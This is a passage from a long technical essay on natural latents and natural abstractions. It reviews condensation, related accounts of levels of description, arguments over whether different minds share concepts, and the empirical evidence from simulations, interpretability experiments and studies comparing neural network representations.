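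One could find the same pairwise concepts without condensation, because a is an exact natural latent over X1 and X2 alone, b over X1 and X3, and c over X2 and X3. Condensation adds a test of whether such latents together account for the whole system. In the xor system, a constant is a natural latent over every pair, so checking pairs would never reveal that the three bits are dependent.

Natural latents have separate mediation and redundancy errors, while a condensation combines them into one excess for each query. *Relating Almost Perfect Condensation Conditions* shows that low scores imply the redundancy and Bayes net conditions of an almost perfect condensation. The converse needs a stronger form of redundancy, because a score also increases when a query is too narrow to determine the latents it fetches.

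Condensation makes the same assumptions about shared observables and probabilities as the translatability theorem. Demski points out that the observables can be concepts the agents already share, rather than things anyone sees directly. As with natural latents, the choice of observables matters, and if the three-bit system's observables are a, b and c themselves, there is no latent to find. The million-bit channel is a problem for condensation too. By Gillen and Chiang's construction, Alice's copy and Bob's constant each give a condensation within about two billionths of a bit of perfect in its owner's model, but they still differ by a million bits.

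According to Demski, Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective, because it suggests there is one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat is more interested in what agents have in common. But as Demski notes, the mathematics of condensation doesn't reflect this difference, since a system that condenses perfectly has an essentially unique set of concepts.

Condensation, like the theory of natural latents, does not account for the computation required, and Eisenstat's paper gives no procedure for finding a good model. A version that replaces probabilities with string lengths has a further problem with small observables. *A Way to Think About Condensation in the Algorithmic Setting* gives the example of a long random string in which 70% of the bits are ones. The string compresses to about 0.88 bits per bit, but a separate string for each observation needs at least one whole bit.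 The model must either leave the 70% frequency unused or group the observations, which worsens its scores on small queries. One possible fix is to let the shared latent assign probabilities to the other latents and to score each of those by its probability.

### Other accounts of levels

The directory entry *Natural Abstractions* lists two further approaches to levels of description. One is factored space models, developed by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, including Eisenstat. In these models, every possible state of the world is a combination of independent factors, and every variable, coarse or fine, is a function of some of them. Two variables are structurally independent if they depend on no factor in common. If X1 and X2 are the factors in the xor system, X1 and X3 are not structurally independent, because both depend on X1. They are statistically independent, but only because X2 is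 a fair bit. If X2 were 0 nine times in ten, X3 would usually equal X1. Factored space models therefore distinguish accidental independence from independence that survives a change of probabilities. They also allow some variables to be exact functions of others, which ordinary causal diagrams handle badly.

Fernando Rosas and colleagues study when a coarse description can run on its own. A level is informationally closed if the finer details don't help predict its future once its own past is known. It is computationally closed if the smallest machine that predicts the level is a simplified version of the smallest machine that predicts the details. In the two-room building, where a minute's motion mixes the molecule thoroughly within a room, the current room predicts the next minute's room exactly as well as the precise position does. The room is therefore an exactly closed level, although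 the leaky table that describes the molecule has no exact natural latent. A constant is closed too, so closure alone doesn't identify a useful level. Unlike redundancy, closure also doesn't require that the level be readable from a small part of the system.

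## Do the theorems explain why different minds share concepts?

No theorem about natural latents says that a mind will have any particular concept. The translatability theorem says when Alice's latent is a function of Bob's latents, but Bob may never compute that function. To conclude that people, animals and machines end up with the same concepts takes a longer argument, most of which is not mathematics:

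1. Many parts of the world have a natural latent over them. (Empirical claim)
2. Different minds divide the world into the same parts. (Assumption)
3. They assign the same probabilities to what those parts do. (Assumption)
4. Each mind has latents that explain all the dependence between the parts. (Assumption)
5. Each mind's latents therefore determine the natural latent. (Theorem)
6. Minds with little memory keep only the smallest mediator, and minds that can't rely on any one input track what every input reveals. (Intuition)
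7. So many kinds of mind represent the natural latent itself. (Conclusion)

Wentworth and Lorell ask when a wide variety of minds would converge on the same concept, but say in their closing discussion that the question "wasn't the main focus" of their 2025 paper. They present the argument from memory and robustness as something one should "intuitively expect". The assumption that the minds assign equal probabilities is also strong, since the million-bit channel shows how badly rough agreement can fail.

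### Memory and robustness

We can prove the memory argument in a simple case. Suppose Bob sees X1 and keeps a note about it. He must later predict X2 from the note as well as he could have from X1. Once he has the note, X1 doesn't improve his prediction of X2, so the note is a mediator. If an exact natural latent exists, the note determines it and so has at least as much entropy. Bob can compute the natural latent from X1, so it also works as a note, and any other working note with the same entropy is a relabelling of it. In the block table, he would store the one-bit block label instead of the two-bit value of X1.

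This works only if Bob has the right amount of memory. With plenty, he has no reason to discard the private details of X1, and with too little, he and Alice can store completely different information. Suppose X1 and X2 share two independent fair bits, and Alice and Bob can each store only one bit. Alice can keep one of the shared bits and Bob the other, so that each has one bit of information about X2 but their notes have nothing in common. Something else has to determine which part of the natural latent each of them keeps, and their goals are an obvious candidate.

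Limited memory also doesn't explain why people have a concept of dogs. The latent in this case is the general properties of dogs, which include the typical dog genome, about 1.2 gigabytes of data that nobody memorises or could learn by watching dogs. People organise their thoughts around this latent without knowing most of its value, and Wentworth and Lorell consider it an open question why they do.

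The robustness argument concerns a quantity, called a redund, that Bob can compute from whichever observable he gets. The natural latent is the largest redund. But a forecaster who loses one input can make the best use of the other without computing the same quantity from it. Requiring the same quantity from either observable makes more sense for two people who see different things and must still arrive at the same value, as they do when they use a word.

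### Ordering a drink

Wentworth and Lorell suggest that people who want to communicate could look for parts of the world with natural latents and use words for those latents, though they would still have to work out which word goes with which latent. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* develops the idea with a story in which a customer in a foreign bar points to an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those". The bartender checks by pointing to a drawing on the menu, then serves the kind of drink the customer expected. Pointing twice can't have taught either of them how the other classifies drinks.

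The customer and the bartender are both Solomonoff inductors, so description lengths take the place of probabilities. If the bar sells only vodka, each finds a string that is natural over all the visible shots, and the two strings are equivalent. The bartender makes a new shot from his string plus some random detail, and the shot also fits the customer's string.

If the bar sells several drinks, both inductors try to sort them into groups so that each group has its own natural latent and different groups share no information. At most one such grouping exists, because two drinks that share information must go in the same group and two that share none must go in different groups. The customer and the bartender therefore agree on the grouping without discussing it.

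Wentworth and Lorell assume that both inductors already see the room as the same set of individual drinks, which they call their "most egregious simplification". The sorting also breaks easily. A gin and tonic and a martini both contain gin, so they share information and must go in one group. But two gin and tonics also share tonic, which the martini lacks, so the group has no natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell answer that only information beyond the inductors' common background knowledge counts, and that both may already know about gin. They guess that most of this background knowledge is itself organised by natural latents. Agreement about cocktails then depends on earlier agreement about gin, which needs the same kind of explanation.

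A reviewer of the post also objected that categories reflect what people care about, since some features matter more to their decisions than others, and that description length ignores this. The reviewer thought lossy compression theory, which lets one specify which errors matter, might account for some of this.

### Different senses and different goals

In *Abstractions are not Natural*, Harwood makes a general form of this objection, arguing that systems share concepts almost entirely because they are alike. If one system has a colour camera and another has a black-and-white one, only the first will form a concept of blue. A system trained with a penalty on long programs will group cases together, while one trained without it can store a separate response to every case.

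To illustrate the role of goals, Harwood uses a game in which a player moves a cursor around a 6-by-6 grid of black and white squares and flips them. One player scores for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half, while another scores for white squares around the rim and black squares in the middle. The players have identical senses, worlds and limits on program length, but Harwood expects the first to form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half" and the second "rim" and "middle". He says that if the natural abstraction hypothesis holds only for systems with similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

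In the discussion below the post, a defender of the hypothesis accepted only that the systems must share most of their environment. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, but they developed concepts of both as their abilities grew. Different goals shouldn't matter either, as long as those goals reward general-purpose ability and the systems actually acquire it. If such systems still failed to converge, the hypothesis would be false. Weaker agents may use only some of the natural abstractions. An agent could also do without them, but it would then need something like a quantum-level simulation of its surroundings, which would take an exponentially large amount of computing.

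This reply makes the hypothesis testable only if a system's ability can be measured without counting whether it has the right concepts. Otherwise, defenders of the hypothesis could call any system with strange concepts insufficiently capable.

The grid game doesn't contradict the theorems. If the starting colours are random and independent, a constant is the natural latent over any two parts of the board, so the theorems don't predict any shared concept. "Top half" is useful without being natural. The result is different for someone who sees finished boards without knowing which player made them. The two players' perfect boards differ on nine squares in the left half and nine in the right, so either half reveals who played. Once the player is known, the whole pattern is fixed, so neither half gives any more information about the other. The player's identity is therefore an exact natural latent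 over the two halves, and anyone who wants to predict one half from the other needs it, whatever their own goals. One of Harwood's readers made a similar point, that if both players used the same board, each would have to learn the other's concepts to predict its moves.

Different senses change which latents are natural, because they change the observables. In the block table, an observer who can only see whether each value is odd or even finds the two observables independent and doesn't need the block label. If Alice's senses are sharper than Bob's, so that everything he sees is a function of what she sees in the same part of the world, then her natural latent also mediates between his observables. By Mediator Determines Redund, it therefore determines his natural latent. For example, someone with a colour camera can recover the natural latents of someone with a black-and-white one, but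 not always the other way round.

Wentworth has accepted that natural abstractions depend on the senses, so an observer with different senses could end up with different summaries. He was replying to someone who doubted that pressure would be a useful concept to an agent that cared only about the position of one particular gas particle. Wentworth argued that chaos makes the particle's later position unpredictable for anyone without extremely precise measurements. Such an agent therefore can't choose a better summary than pressure, temperature and volume, though it can discard even more information.

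On goals, he gave the example of a game that reveals how to win only near the end. Until then, players don't know what they will need, so they collect resources, information and general-purpose tools. He thinks that people are in this position, and that any AI system powerful enough to be dangerous will be too. This would explain why such minds can pick up each other's concepts when they need them, but it doesn't show that they will be using the same ones at any given time.

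### Who decides what the parts are?

Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the agreed observables as separated in space or time, though the mathematics doesn't require them to be. Wentworth relies on locality to explain why minds would divide the world in similar ways, but the 2023 reviewers' centre-of-mass example had left that argument in doubt.

But the agents don't need to choose the same parts. Suppose temperature is natural over four distant chunks of gas, and Alice studies two of them while Bob studies the other two. Temperature is natural over each pair, and since a natural latent is unique up to relabelling, Alice and Bob both arrive at it. By the same reasoning, two people who have never seen the same dog can share a concept of dogs, if each has seen enough of them.

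Locality also leaves open how large the parts should be. A reader pointed out that no single atom, and hardly any small clump of atoms outside the DNA, shows whether an animal is a dog or a cat, so strong redundancy over atoms is far too strict. Weak redundancy is too lenient, since one can lose far more than a single atom and still recognise the dog. Wentworth would like a condition in between, such as requiring that most random 2% samples of the atoms be enough. The obvious version fails because constructions like the xor system can spread a secret so that any large enough sample reveals it but smaller ones reveal nothing. He hopes to rule these out by limiting how much information each part can hold.

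### Is coarse-graining a choice?

Another objection comes from the philosophy of physics and concerns the theory's usual example, a gas. To describe a gas by a few large-scale quantities, a physicist has to choose how to group its microscopic states. Boltzmann's entropy counts the microscopic states that fit a given large-scale description, but positions and velocities are continuous, so the physicist must first divide the possibilities into cells, and the laws of motion don't determine how big the cells should be. Entropy calculated from the exact probabilities never increases, and it increases only once someone has chosen a coarser description. Temperature also has no single microscopic meaning, because it is average kinetic energy in a simple gas but something else in radiation.

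The objection also concerns the data, because everything that today's AI systems have learned from was produced by human instruments, designed around human senses and theories. These systems may therefore be converging on a human-scale picture of the world rather than on the world's own structure. A system trained only on simulations of quantum mechanics or on cosmological data might form quite different concepts. Combining all the data might not help, because the theories that physicists use at different scales don't merge smoothly into one another. The objection disputes the claim that the important latents in the real world generally satisfy the theorems' conditions, not the theorems themselves.

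The theorems answer part of this well. Once the observables and their probabilities are fixed, the conditions determine the grouping. In the block table, a finer grouping than the block label fails redundancy and a coarser one fails mediation. Temperature doesn't need a single microscopic meaning either. If gas and radiation are in equilibrium in the same oven, either one reveals the temperature, which is all redundancy requires. But some choice remains, because no way of rounding the temperature brings both errors to zero. The theorems also don't address the point about data, since they take the observables and probabilities as given.

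### Convergence without naturalness

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a 2026 essay, explains shared concepts mainly by shared data and shared pressures. It compares concepts to the bodies of sharks and dolphins, which look alike because both animals must swim fast and efficiently. Their shape also depends on having a backbone, which evolved only once, and squid and octopuses hunt in the same water with completely different bodies. Similarly, two learners with similar data and pressures may arrive at the same concept, but a change in how they are built could lead them to a different one.

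Almost every learner is under pressure to compress. An apple has about 10^25 atomic degrees of freedom, but a few numbers for its position and movement are often enough. The essay therefore predicts that aliens would discover arithmetic, geometry and roughly solid objects, but would share concepts such as money and promises only if they studied Earth or learned from human data.

Its main example involves image classifiers. These usually label photographs as people do, but a barely visible change to a photograph of an apple can make one label it a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once and required the answers to agree. The changes needed to fool these classifiers made sense to people. When a picture of a cloud was altered to be classified as a mountain, for example, it gained a dark outline and the white of the cloud became snow. The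 more human-like concept thus depended on the classifiers' design as well as on the photographs.

A defender of natural latents could interpret this result differently, because if each resolution counts as an observable, requiring the same answer at every resolution is close to imposing redundancy. But the researchers had to impose it, since ordinary training on photographs had not produced it.

One reader found the contrast between natural and convergent abstractions unclear. Nearly all learners face pressure to predict well and to save time and memory, and a concept that every learner under those pressures adopts looks much like a natural one. The difference would show up in learners that share a world but have different data and designs. Comparing two networks trained on similar human photographs can't distinguish the hypotheses, because both predict that the networks will agree.

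According to the essay, a concept that is merely convergent may match a human one on ordinary cases but differ from it when someone optimises hard for the concept. Approximate natural latents have the same weakness. The leaky table's two natural latents rarely disagree, but someone searching for cases where one is "high" and the other "low" can choose from eight of the sixteen cells. The theorem bounds the average error, which doesn't rule out the disagreements such a search would find.

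### Starting from competence

Other theorems show that an agent with certain abilities must contain a model of its environment. Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved one in 2025 for agents that pursue goals over many steps in an environment they can fully observe. If the agent's success rate is at least some fixed fraction of the best possible agent's, its choices reveal the probabilities with which its actions change the environment, and longer tasks reveal them more precisely.

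For example, suppose pulling a lever opens a door 30% of the time. The agent must choose whether to aim for the door to open at most k times in the next 100 pulls, or more than k times. An ideal agent switches from one goal to the other when k is about 30. If an agent's choice only needs to succeed at least half as often as the better one, the goal it chooses must still have at least a one in three chance of success, so it must switch somewhere between 28 and 32. By varying k, an outsider can infer the lever's probability from the agent's choices. An agent that plans only one step ahead doesn't need such a model.

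Aran Nayebi extended this approach in 2026 to agents that see only part of their environment. To do well on average, such an agent needs a memory that works like a belief about what it can't see. The memory must distinguish past experiences that call for different bets about the future, so it resembles the note that Bob keeps about X1 in the memory argument.

These results help to explain why capable minds would make similar predictions, whereas the natural latent theorems assume that they do. They also offer a measure of ability that doesn't rely on concepts, which the reply to Harwood needed. But competence gives only approximate agreement. If one agent thinks the lever has a 1% chance of working on each pull and another thinks the chance is 2^-50, both will bet that the door stays shut for the next 68 pulls. They can pass the same tests and still disagree in the way that makes translation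 fail in the million-bit channel.

A mind's competence is also weak evidence of how it explains what it predicts. Alice's and Bob's models of the two coin flips do equally well on every bet, although only hers includes a coin type. The world model that Richens and colleagues recover consists of probabilities for changes between given states. It needn't exist as a separate part of the agent, and it doesn't group the states into concepts. The natural latent theorems do identify a variable that every adequate explanation must determine, if such a variable exists.

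### Could "good" be a natural latent?

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* ends by discussing moral concepts. The behaviour of Claude Opus 3, an older language model from Anthropic, has led some people to think that training can find a general and perhaps natural concept of good. If the concept is natural in a strong sense, training a capable learner on human data might be enough to teach it something close to goodness, and handing decisions to AI systems would be less risky. If learners converge on the concept only under narrow conditions, human and AI ideas of good may agree in most cases but diverge once an AI system optimises hard for its own version. The essay leaves open which is true.

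Commenters on the essay doubted the idea or put conditions on it. One, who otherwise defended natural abstractions, guessed that different kinds of agents would not reliably arrive at "good" as humans understand it, though the concept might be natural for an agent trying to predict humans. Another argued that moral instincts evolved to help primates cooperate in large groups of mostly unrelated individuals, so human cultures would share an idea of good but intelligent colony-dwelling insects might not.

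The natural latent conditions let us say what the candidate would be. Wentworth and Lorell have argued that laws are natural in this way, even though people invent them. Citizens, police and courts all act on the same laws, so an observer can learn the laws from any large group of these people, and changing the laws requires changing their behaviour. Similarly, an observer could learn much of what one half of a society calls good from the moral judgments of the other half. The mediation condition is harder to satisfy, because members of a family or religion share views that the society as a whole does not, and each such group would need its own latent.

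Such a latent would be what a particular population judges to be good, including any mistakes its members share. One reader warned that "seems good but is actually bad" may be just as natural a concept as "good", so someone who found one of them inside a trained system would still have to tell it apart from the other. Another pointed out that concepts determine how people classify the world, while instincts determine what they want. People understand both egoism and altruism without being wholly egoistic or altruistic, and an AI system could likewise predict human moral judgments accurately without caring about them.

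## Have natural latents been found in data or in trained neural networks?

Nobody appears to have published the mediation and redundancy errors of a latent in a trained neural network or in a dataset gathered from the physical world. Wentworth and Lorell have computed these errors for systems whose latents they built in themselves, such as the 24 noisy instruments. For the iris flowers, they measured how well two sets of cluster labels translate into each other, which naturality is meant to guarantee, but they did not measure naturality itself. The other relevant work consists of an early simulation, some projects that mostly failed, and extensive research on how similar networks are to one another.

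### A simulated network with short summaries

Wentworth's simulation dates from 2021, two years before the natural latent conditions, and tested the older idea that the information relevant far away fits into a short summary. He connected 50,000 variables in a random triangular mesh, so that most pairs were many steps apart, as they are in physical space. Each variable was a randomly weighted sum of its parents, plus independent, normally distributed noise. He had in mind a solid object whose molecules push on one another elastically while heat jostles them.

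He then picked two distant neighbourhoods, of 109 and 129 variables, and computed the table of covariances between them. A singular value decomposition breaks this table into pairs of weighted sums, one from each neighbourhood. Across the two neighbourhoods, each sum covaries only with its partner, and the singular value is the size of that covariance. For normally distributed variables, the number of nonzero singular values is how many numbers one must compute from the first neighbourhood to predict the second as well as possible.

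The first singular value was about 599,000, and the next ones were 122, 0.19 and 0.001. Wentworth attributed values of about 0.001 and below to numerical error and concluded that the summary needed at most seven numbers, and probably about three. A third neighbourhood gave a similar answer. The first neighbourhood's two leading summary numbers were nearly the same whichever distant neighbourhood he compared it with (correlations were about 0.996). When he enlarged a neighbourhood, its boundary grew but the number of summary numbers stayed about the same, so the summary was not just a list of the boundary variables.

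When Wentworth used a random graph in which every variable is only a few steps from every other, the summaries grew to 10 or 12 numbers, and the match between vantage points became inconsistent. He set the typical weight at the border between two uninteresting cases, one in which noise wipes out everything and one in which the whole system moves together. He reasoned that a system with short summaries at that border should have them at other weights too.

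This is decent evidence that one kind of system has short summaries, and the slides of *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* rely on the same singular values. But the system was linear by construction, and covariance doesn't measure information in bits. A covariance of 0.19 is negligible between two quantities with standard deviations in the hundreds, but between two with standard deviations of 0.45 it means a correlation of 0.94, or about 1.5 bits of mutual information. Using correlations instead would have given the mediation error of the three-figure summary directly, and would also have shown how well the second neighbourhood reveals that summary.

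### From linear systems to image generators

Wentworth planned to extend the method to chaotic systems by treating small regions of them as linear. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* explains why this failed. In a chaotic system, a trajectory wanders far away and eventually comes back close to where it started. This return depends on what happens outside any small region, so no local approximation can show which information chaos will wipe out. By late 2021, Wentworth nevertheless felt "very close" to a program that would take a low-level simulation and output its natural abstractions.

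A year later he had no such program. He and a collaborator had tried to compute abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple grid world whose cells switch on and off according to their neighbours, but it basically hadn't worked. An attempt to compute local abstractions inside a small network that generates handwritten digits had gone quite well, but he had not written it up.

The first attempt to use natural latents themselves came in late 2023. According to *The Plan − 2024 Update*, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months trying to build an image editor. They tried to edit natural latents inside a standard image-generating network, hoping that these would match human concepts better than the variables other editors use, so that edits would feel like direct changes to things in the picture. They chose the quickest and crudest method at every step. The editor "did not work very well",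 and they learned so little from the failure that they now consider the project a major mistake.

When a reader asked how this fitted with the earlier success on digits, Wentworth said that the results were about equally good but the standard had risen. With the digit network, he had been satisfied to move anything in any natural way, whereas the editor was supposed to do things like move one person's head. Another few weeks of work on fluid mechanics also produced nothing notable, though in principle natural latents should reveal which summary statistics a coarse simulation has to track.

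I don't think these failures are much evidence against the hypothesis, because a crude search may miss natural latents that are there.

They are also not evidence for it. *The Plan − 2025 Update* reports that the pair has since moved its main focus away from natural latents, and it calls the question of how networks represent the structure of their environment "wide open".

### How a test would run

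A researcher would fix the observables, propose a latent, estimate its three errors, and compare them with the errors of a constant latent. The comparison matters most. A constant latent's total error equals the information the observables share.

Take photographs that each show one of ten equally common kinds of animal. Let X1 be the left half of a photograph, X2 the right half, and Λ the kind of animal, which has an entropy of 3.3 bits. Suppose that either half leaves 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the animal, so each half gives 3.0 bits of information about it. Suppose also that the halves share 40 bits, since they have the same lighting, the same background and the same camera. A latent can't explain more of the dependence between two observables than either of them reveals about it:

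I(X1;X2|Λ) ≥ I(X1;X2) − I(X1;Λ).

The mediation error is therefore at least 37 bits. With the two redundancy errors of 0.3 bits each, the total is at least 37.6 bits, compared with 40 bits for the constant. The kind of animal is therefore a poor natural latent, even though it is easy to infer from either half.

Now suppose X1 and X2 are photographs of the same animal from different days, places and cameras, and share only 3.5 bits. The total error could be as low as 1.1 bits, compared with 3.5 bits for a constant latent. A test of whether "dog" is natural therefore depends heavily on using observables that are far apart, and a researcher who cuts up single images will mostly find lighting and texture.

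People disagree about which data to start from. Wentworth prefers image networks to language models because he cares about patterns in the physical world and thinks pixels relate to physical objects more directly than words do. Readers replied that text is far cleaner than a grid of pixels and maps more naturally onto human concepts. One added that interpretability techniques often work better on larger language models.

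### Why the errors are hard to measure

Redundancy is the easier condition to check. The average log loss of any predictor trained to guess Λ from X1 is an upper bound on H(Λ|X1), so a low loss means the error is small.

Mediation has no such shortcut. Its error is a difference between two entropies,

I(X1;X2|Λ) = H(X2|Λ) − H(X2|Λ, X1),

and a predictor gives only an upper limit on each. If X1 doesn't help the predictor guess X2 once it has Λ, perhaps nothing is left to explain, or perhaps the predictor can't see it. When X2 is an encrypted copy of X1, every practical predictor will report that the two are independent, although they share everything.

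Large amounts of shared information are hard to measure from samples, even without encryption. Suppose X2 is always an exact copy of X1, a long random string. If the strings come from a fixed list of 10^14, the copies share 46.5 bits. If they can be any string of a million bits, the copies share a million bits. A researcher with a million examples would have only a 0.5% chance of seeing any string twice in the first case, and would see no repeats in the second. Because the two samples look alike, no method can reliably tell 46.5 bits from a million without further assumptions.

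A generative model avoids part of the problem because it supplies probabilities. If X1 and X2 are the two halves of a document, a language model can compute the exact probability of the second half given the first. But the probability of the second half on its own is an average over every possible first half.

Network activations pose another difficulty because they are continuous. An exact activation usually identifies the input that produced it, so it is in effect a copy of the input, and its entropy is infinite if the inputs are continuous too. Researchers therefore have to round the activations or add noise. Each extra binary digit of precision can add one bit per unit, or 4,096 bits for a layer of 4,096 units, so the errors depend on the chosen precision, which the theory doesn't specify. The theory also doesn't specify what a natural latent should look like inside a network. *The Plan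 − 2025 Update* lists the question of which representations are natural among the next bottlenecks.

Wentworth and Lorell expected that people would usually find some internal signal by any convenient method, then check whether it satisfied the conditions over some choice of variables. A reader asked whether the checks would be statistical, based on many samples, or would follow from the network's mechanism. The latter would be preferable for anyone worried about rare inputs. The answer was that this was a big open question.

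### Which observables?

Adragna raised another problem with the phrase "over some choice of variables", using a collection of dogs as an example. "Dog" may be a natural latent over all of them, but any subset of the dogs shares further properties, such as having three legs and grey fur, and so has its own natural latent. Thirty dogs have about a billion subsets, so a dataset is almost certain to contain natural latents somewhere. Adragna asked which of these we should expect an advanced AI system to learn.

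One answer is that some latents are natural over much larger parts of the world than others. Cats live all over the Earth, so what they have in common shows up in many places, while what three particular cats have in common does not. This gives a way to rank latents, but not an obviously good one. The common features of an obscure microbe may occupy far more of the world than those of cats, yet most agents have no reason to care about the microbe.

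A researcher testing for a natural latent should name the observables before looking for the latent. Otherwise they can keep changing the observables until something passes.

### Can the hypothesis fail?

The 2023 reviewers worried that there had been no major experiment almost two years after Wentworth announced his project, even though experiments were the original reason for developing the theory. They thought ordinary interpretability research was already making progress on whether networks learn the same features, and they doubted that the theory had come much closer to a test.

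The reviewers also sketched an experiment in which one would train a generative model on images of handwritten digits, then look for a latent that keeps as little information about the image as possible while making all 784 pixels independent. They hoped this latent would consist of the digit and the style of the handwriting. They saw several flaws in their plan, including that the latent might contain exactly that information in an unreadable form, and that the generative model might assign high probabilities to images that look nothing like digits.

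Wentworth liked the idea. He said he had run similar checks on digit networks the previous summer and already had plenty of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, though not all of it was easy to show to others. He was still working out the details, and he said it was hard to know what an experiment measures when testing those. This is a reasonable defence of doing theory first, but it gives an outsider no reason to believe the hypothesis.

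Other critics suspect that no result could count against the hypothesis. One reader of the review pointed out that it concerns "most" cognitive systems, so a defender can dismiss any system with strange concepts as an exception. Another asked what would count as strong evidence against it if examples of systems that hadn't converged did not. A third thought the work needed learning theory, because a claim about what all minds learn should take into account how much data and computation each concept requires.

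A commenter on the 2025 update was harsher. He thought Wentworth and Lorell had jumped from a few examples to a general theory that was probably too simple to be useful, and he recommended studying particular words in detail before generalising. He said he had not followed the research closely since mid-2024.

Much of this dispute comes from treating three claims as one:

- The theorems are true. Proofs settle this, and no experiment bears on it.
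- The parts of the world that people care about have good natural latents. This is an empirical claim about data, and it could be false for dogs and true for gases.
- Trained networks represent those latents. This is an empirical claim about networks.

The translatability theorem connects the last two claims only for a network that predicts the observables correctly and whose internal variables explain all the dependence between them. The second claim can hold while the third fails. For example, let X1 be 100 random bits and S a secret set of 50 positions. Let X2 be another 100 random bits, except that the number of ones in S is odd in both strings or even in both. Whether that number is odd is an exact natural latent, because either string determines it and the strings are independent given it. Someone who guesses that the rule has this form can find S from little more than a hundred pairs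 of strings by solving linear equations.

Networks that learn by gradual adjustment do very badly at such problems. A reader of the 2025 update explained that they learn large solutions in pieces, each of which has to improve the predictions a little, and here no piece helps until all of them are in place. The time needed grows exponentially with the size of the set. Such a network would treat the strings as unrelated and have no counterpart of the natural latent.

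Finding recognisable concepts inside a network doesn't establish the third claim either, because a network may represent many things that aren't natural latents over anything interesting.

### Do networks resemble one another?

Most of the evidence cited for shared concepts comes from comparing networks with one another. The best-known example is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), in which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge on a common representation of reality as they grow and learn more tasks. Wentworth and Lorell cite it as evidence of convergence.

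Huh and colleagues compared image networks with language models using captioned pictures. For each picture and its caption, they found the most similar pictures according to the image network and the most similar captions according to the language model, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. Better language models agreed more with the image networks. But the overlap reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference.

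They also had a mathematical argument that is closer to the natural latent theorems. An ideal learner that is trained to distinguish things that occur together from things that don't will give items a and b a similarity of

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

apart from a constant. Two such learners that face the same probabilities will therefore end up with the same similarities. As in the translatability theorem, the agents have to agree on the probabilities. Unlike that theorem, the argument also needs them to have the same kind of training objective.

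In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that common similarity scores rise with the width and depth of the networks, whether or not the networks have learned anything in common. For example, if two random layers have far more units than there are test items, every item is about equally far from every other item in both layers, so the layers look alike. The researchers corrected for such effects by comparing each score with scores for shuffled items. Most of the apparent convergence in measures of overall geometry then disappeared, but agreement about which items are near neighbours remained.

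Neither result measures translation in the sense of the theorems. Suppose one network represents each input by the pair (100u, v) and another by (100u, w), where u, v and w are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A standard measure that compares the covariances of the two representations gives a similarity of 0.99999999, even though the second representation contains no information about v. Conversely, (10u, v) and (u, 10v) have very different geometry, but each is a simple function of the other.

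Translation between embeddings is closer to what the theorems are about. A text embedding is a list of numbers that a network assigns to a passage, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings. Jha and colleagues, in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), trained a translator between different embedding networks without giving it any passage embedded by both. Its output had to look like real embeddings from the target network, and translating that output back had to recover the originals. The cosine similarity between its output and the correct embedding was as high as 0.92, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction. Even at 0.92, about 15% of the squared length of the embedding is unexplained.

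Both embeddings contain most of the passage's content, so it is no surprise that some function converts one into the other. It is more interesting that a network can learn this function without matched examples, but the natural latent theorems don't address how easy a translation is to find. Jha and colleagues didn't measure mediation or redundancy, and all their networks had learned from human text.

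### Features that depend on the search

Similarity between whole layers doesn't show that networks divide the world into the same concepts. To find individual concepts, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on one part of the language model Llama 3 8B. The autoencoders differed only in the random numbers they started from, but they shared only about 30% of their features. Good natural latents over the same observables must be nearly equivalent, so most of these features can't be natural latents over any one fixed set of observables. This result reflects the method more than the language model, because sparse autoencoders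 select features that reconstruct the activations with few features active at a time, whether or not those features meet either natural latent condition.

*SharedSAE* (2026) describes an autoencoder with a single dictionary of features for four language models. Of 90 features examined, 88 each fitted one label in all four models. Strengthening the same feature pushed each model's output toward the same concept. However, the training rewarded the autoencoder for using shared features, and a good average score for automatic labels doesn't guarantee that a network has learned a particular feature. The researchers also say that two models may associate a feature with similar contexts but use it differently.

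One could turn this into a redundancy test by treating each model's activations on a given text as an observable, which would make a shared feature a candidate redund. But all four models receive the same text, so any information about it that all their activations encode is redundant in this sense. Mediation would require the shared features to account for everything the activations have in common.

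A dictionary of separate features may also be a poor fit for how networks represent concepts. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, collects cases in which a network arranges a concept along a curve. Language models place the months of the year in a loop, for example. In one model the researchers found a curve of words that rhyme approximately with "-ore", which a sparse autoencoder had broken into 23 features. It would be hard to guess that the model was tracking rhyme from labels such as words beginning with "Port", the word "Corporate" in titles, and human evolutionary history.

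Goodfire also trained a network to predict images of a car on a hill and found that its activations represent the car's position as a point on a curve. Moving the activations along the curve moved the car smoothly in the predicted image, but moving them in a straight line between two points on the curve garbled the image or made the car jump. A researcher who tested one straight direction at a time could therefore miss the network's representation of position. A feature that covers only part of a curve can still be a good redund, since it is a function of the position on the curve, but it would be a poor mediator because it omits the rest of the curve.

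### Convergence caused by training

A proof exists that some networks learn identical representations, but its cause is different from the one in the natural latent theory. The networks in Ziyin and Chuang, in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, are deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply their input by a matrix, placed between two fixed, invertible matrices. Two layers A and B count as perfectly aligned if, for every pair of inputs,

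c hA(x1) · hA(x2) = hB(x1) · hB(x2),

where h is a layer's activation and c is one constant for all pairs. The layers then differ only by a rotation and a change of scale.

Ziyin and Chuang prove that two such networks with different widths, depths and training data reach perfect alignment if both learn by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps using random samples of the data. Most solutions that fit the data equally well are not aligned, but the random steps in effect add a small penalty that only aligned solutions minimise. The result can fail in at least six ways, for instance if the two networks' data are unrelated, or if each step uses all the data, which removes the randomness.

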